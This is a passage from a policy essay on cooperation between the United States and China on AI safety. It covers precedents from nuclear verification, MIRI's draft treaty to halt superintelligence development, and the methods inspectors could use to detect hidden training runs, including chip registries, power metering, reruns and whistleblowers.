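| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

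Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it confirms claims about models without making them more capable. If a developer says that it trained a model on a certain data set, its partner needs a way to check that claim, which is a different problem from finding out what the data were. The remaining risks come from the verification tools. Designing a device that monitors chips may require revealing details of the chips, and a partner who helps to design it could build in a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

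Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for guarding a model against theft. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The drawback is that governments and companies try to write standards that favour their own products.

Shared infrastructure, such as a computer cluster for safety research, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. Sharing evaluations, which test what a model can do, could also help a rival improve its models, because the techniques testers use to get the best possible performance also make a model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also draw on knowledge that neither government wants to share. Treasury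 Secretary Bessent nevertheless expects the official dialogue to compare ways of testing models, so officials may be starting with one of the harder areas.

The grades are the judgement of 22 researchers, all at European or North American institutions, and have no experimental support. No grade is higher than moderate, so the ranking depends on small differences. The group also did not consider the benefits of cooperation, and an area could be safe to share because little of value comes out of it. This concern seems fair for protocols but not for verification, where a tool is worth much more if both sides helped to build it.

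American and Chinese scientists already work together a good deal. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans. It was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data, although most American papers on the subject had no foreign author. *Whose fairness?* (2026), which covers only research on bias in AI, found 13 papers with both American and Chinese authors, compared with 29 for the United States and Britain, 17 for the United States and Canada and 14 for the United States and Germany. About 3 per cent of the 389 papers with American authors had a Chinese co-author. The two counts cover different fields, so they do not show that collaboration has declined.

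### Two precedents

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither ratified the treaty for 16 years, largely because Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists took instruments to a test in Nevada in August, and American scientists took theirs to one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviet side preferred distant seismometers. After comparing the methods, the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

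The experiment let each side measure the other's explosion without learning how the bomb worked. It also led both governments to accept a limit that had existed only on paper. AI researchers would have to develop ways to measure compliance before there is a limit, because the United States and China have not agreed on one. They would also lack the rapidly improving relations that the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1988.

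The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own. Bucknall and colleagues note that the aircraft could also carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so members could count tanks without photographing everything in fine detail. An inspector's instrument in a data centre should likewise record enough to reveal a violation but too little to steal a model. The treaty also shows how such arrangements can end, since the United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

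Scientists at the Venice and Shanghai dialogues called for work on verification, but neither government appears to have started a joint programme. A joint programme would require them to give up little except some secrecy about their hardware.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, wants far more than joint research. Its staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a complete draft treaty that would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The limits depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a new model:

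| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²²** | No report or approval |
| **10²² to 10²⁴** | The developer submits its code and data, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| **Above 10²⁴** | Banned |

Further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³ calculations, but people could keep using the models they already had. The limits are strict, since DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its V3 model in 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the line low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

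The draft would also require owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to place them in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. They could still own the chips and use them remotely. Governments would ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, makes training cheaper or easier to spread over many sites, or improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

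An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and each member could veto its decisions. A technical body would keep the register of chips and coordinate inspections, while both powers continued their own intelligence work. If either suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, with access required within 24 hours. Each country could be subject to up to 20 of these inspections a year.

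A serious flaw in this part of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Since the draft's council has only two members, it would be simpler to give each a fixed number of inspections that the other cannot refuse.

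Enforcement is also difficult. Scher and colleagues argue that violators must fear consequences. The draft starts with sanctions but allows sabotage and military attacks on data centres as a last resort. Threats of such attacks are hard to believe between two nuclear powers, and carrying them out could start the war that cooperation is supposed to prevent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in developing new models. China would lose its chance to take that lead, and companies would lose much of the future growth that investors have paid for. In return, each government would gain some assurance that the other was not building a system nobody could control.

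Scher and colleagues know that neither government would sign this now. They describe one way of reaching it in six stages:

1. The two leaders issue a declaration on AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Governments begin to track chips.
2. Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
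3. The two powers negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its social effects.
6. Developers build superintelligence with those safeguards.

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, which is part of the second stage. They had not issued the declaration that begins the first stage, and there was no public sign that they had exchanged lists of data centres.

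### Ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm both that declared computing is what its owner says it is and that no undeclared computing is going on elsewhere. It concludes that states could eventually do both, but that many of the necessary tools do not exist yet or lack serious testing. This conclusion applies only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which is well above the limit in MIRI's draft.

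**Chip registries** would list the type, number, location and serial numbers of each owner's chips. Inspectors could compare the lists with manufacturers' sales records to look for chips that had disappeared after sale. New chips are fairly easy to follow because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Older chips are harder to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them.

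A trusted server could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and suggests checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for later treaties. A registry shows a rival where a country's computing power is, including possible military targets. It also misses smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

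**Inspectors inside a data centre** can count chips, seal cabinets and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, but if they cannot establish what the chips are doing, they can require the owner to switch them off and confirm that they stay off. Inspectors may also notice weaknesses in the building's security, which is a risk for the owner. Military sites are the greatest difficulty. The draft allows lighter checks there, which may be the only way to get the armed forces to accept it but would also give a cheating government an obvious hiding place.

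**Power meters** can detect AI training because the chips in a large run calculate together, then exchange results, about once a second. The building's power use therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm, which doesn't happen when the chips are answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute samples of simulated power data, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise tested hid the training in up to 73 per cent of samples, but a full day of measurement still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small trials, the disguise also raised the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent.

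A meter on the incoming cable reveals little more than how busy the site is and what sort of work it is doing. It can give false alarms because other work with a similar cycle also triggers it, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested it on a real data centre. They found a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for a day's measurement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that about 500 data centres have a capacity above 10 megawatts. At that rate, daily checks at 500 sites would produce about 180 false alarms a year, so inspectors would need a quick way to resolve them.

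**Inspectors can check a declared training run** by repeating parts of it. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, and an inspector reruns the training between some of these copies to see whether the results match. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. Rerunning 20 at random would use 2 per cent of the original compute and expose the fraud about 88 per cent of the time. Rerunning 44 would expose it about 99 per cent of the time.

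Reruns require the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the checks on small clusters that both sides can guard. Even when nobody cheats, a rerun can give slightly different results because chips may add numbers in a different order, and a cheat could exploit whatever margin the inspectors allow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording evidence of what passes between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors more to compare, but it cannot find undeclared chips.

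Inspectors can also add up the declared work and compare it with an estimate, based on power meter readings, of how much work the chips did. The comparison must be very precise. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, an error of 10 per cent could hide the work of 1,000 chips for a month, which is enough for two of the training runs that MIRI's draft would ban.

**Whistleblowers** can report any kind of violation, including one at a site that no inspector knows about. The draft would cancel secrecy agreements that stop them from speaking and offer them and their families asylum. A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. A government can lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff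 and threatening them. Informants may also reveal military or commercial secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty, and either government could treat that as spying.

### A secret training run

Suppose a government signs the treaty, hides some H100s and trains a model with 10²⁴ calculations, the most allowed. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, half its top speed with 8-bit numbers. A thousand chips would then need 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days. The table gives training times and power use for other clusters, with power use based on the 130 megawatts that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates for 100,000 chips. The last column simplifies MIRI's ratings of which methods would be very useful to foreign inspectors.

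| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Power | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 3 hours | 130 MW | Satellites, power records, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| **10,000** | 28 hours | 13 MW | The same |
| **1,000** | 12 days | 1.3 MW | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| **100** | 117 days | 0.13 MW | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| **16** | 2 years | 0.02 MW | Sales records, whistleblowers |

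The assumed training speed is optimistic. DeepSeek trained V3 at about a third of that speed, though on chips with slower links. At DeepSeek's pace, 1,000 chips would take about 39 days. The draft expects inspectors to find clusters of this size within ten days of the treaty taking effect, which would leave less than two days to spare at the assumed speed.

A cluster of 1,000 chips would probably escape notice from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten put the reliable limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, nearly eight times what the cluster would use. Its chips would not stand out in sales records either, because Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner, and 200,000 would fill 200 clusters of this size. Existing export rules would not prevent a training run of 10²⁴ operations. A Chinese company can rent roughly 760 H100s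 at one foreign site before the supplier needs a licence, and those chips could complete the run in about 15 days. Inspectors would therefore depend mainly on someone who knew about the run reporting it.

But this violation would gain the cheat very little, because anyone can already download better models. A government that wanted a real advantage would need much more compute. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the limit, would take 1,000 chips more than three years. 10,000 chips could finish it in about four months, but they would draw about 13 megawatts, and satellites would have a good chance of finding the site. Verification is therefore weakest just above the limit and becomes stronger as violations become more dangerous. If an agreement made it possible to detect large violations reliably, each side would need less trust in the other before holding back, even if small violations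 went undetected.

### Better algorithms and scattered chips

That reassurance lasts only as long as dangerous models need many chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 1,000 chips today. After a year at the slowest rate, developers could train an equally capable one in the same time with 333 chips. At the fastest rate they would need only 17, almost few enough to escape monitoring under the draft. Even at the slowest rate, the number would fall to 16 in less than four years.

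Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty must therefore restrict research as well as chips. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people may be essential, so governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. Such monitoring would severely intrude on people who had done nothing wrong. It would also be less reliable than counting chips, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can develop a new idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse the methods for checking such bans, and that publishing the methods could help people evade them. Barnett adds that watching human researchers will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research.

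Many chips are already in unknown hands. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control new chips and monitor known data centres even as the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run falls. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings and there are far more places to search. Barnett answers that a few large data centres still hold most of the world's AI computing power, so an early agreement would cover most of it. That is true, but a cheat needs only enough chips for one dangerous training run, however small a share of the total.

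Models are even harder to recover than chips. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch even small clusters.

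MIRI's plan therefore assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave in use. This was easier to accept in 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. If models as good as Mythos Preview at finding software flaws count as too dangerous, the treaty would already have to control how people use AI as well as how developers train it.

### Governments that refuse to slow down

Neither government wants a limit. President Trump wants to keep America's lead, and even the *Qiushi* essay contained no call for Chinese developers to slow down. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President J. D. Vance, who was unsure whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, since China might continue. Verification could partly resolve that doubt. Trump's position is harder to change, because a leader who expects to win has less reason to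 want a limit, even if everyone would obey it.

Barnett replies that leaders may change their minds and should make sure they still have a choice when they do. He sorts the obstacles to restraint by how easily governments could reverse them. They could reverse a refusal to accept inspections or the influence of AI companies, but the spread of chips would be difficult to reverse. Better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Governments might therefore agree on restraint too late for it to be practical.

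The preparations Barnett recommends would not slow AI development much, if at all. Governments would find out where chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They would also fund research on monitoring and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. Washington and Beijing could exchange the locations of their main data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites, as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive checks. However, those inspectors counted government-owned weapons, whereas private companies own most AI chips and would want to protect their secrets from competitors as well as foreign states.

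Barnett is also one of the four people who wrote MIRI's draft, so his paper is not independent support for it. He gives good reasons to think delay makes restraint harder, but he cannot say how much time is left and admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He also recommends keeping chipmaking in a few countries, partly through export controls on the machines it requires. Beijing resents those controls, so they could make China less willing to sign a treaty even if they keep one technically possible.

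Metering a data centre would be a less divisive place to start. Each government could choose one commercial site at home, just as the Joint Verification Experiment needed only one explosion in each country. It could then let engineers from both countries examine and install the meter. The operator would switch between training and ordinary use at times unknown to the visiting engineers, who would try to tell which was which. This test would show whether the method of Kimpson and colleagues works outside a simulation, and neither country would have to stop training anything.
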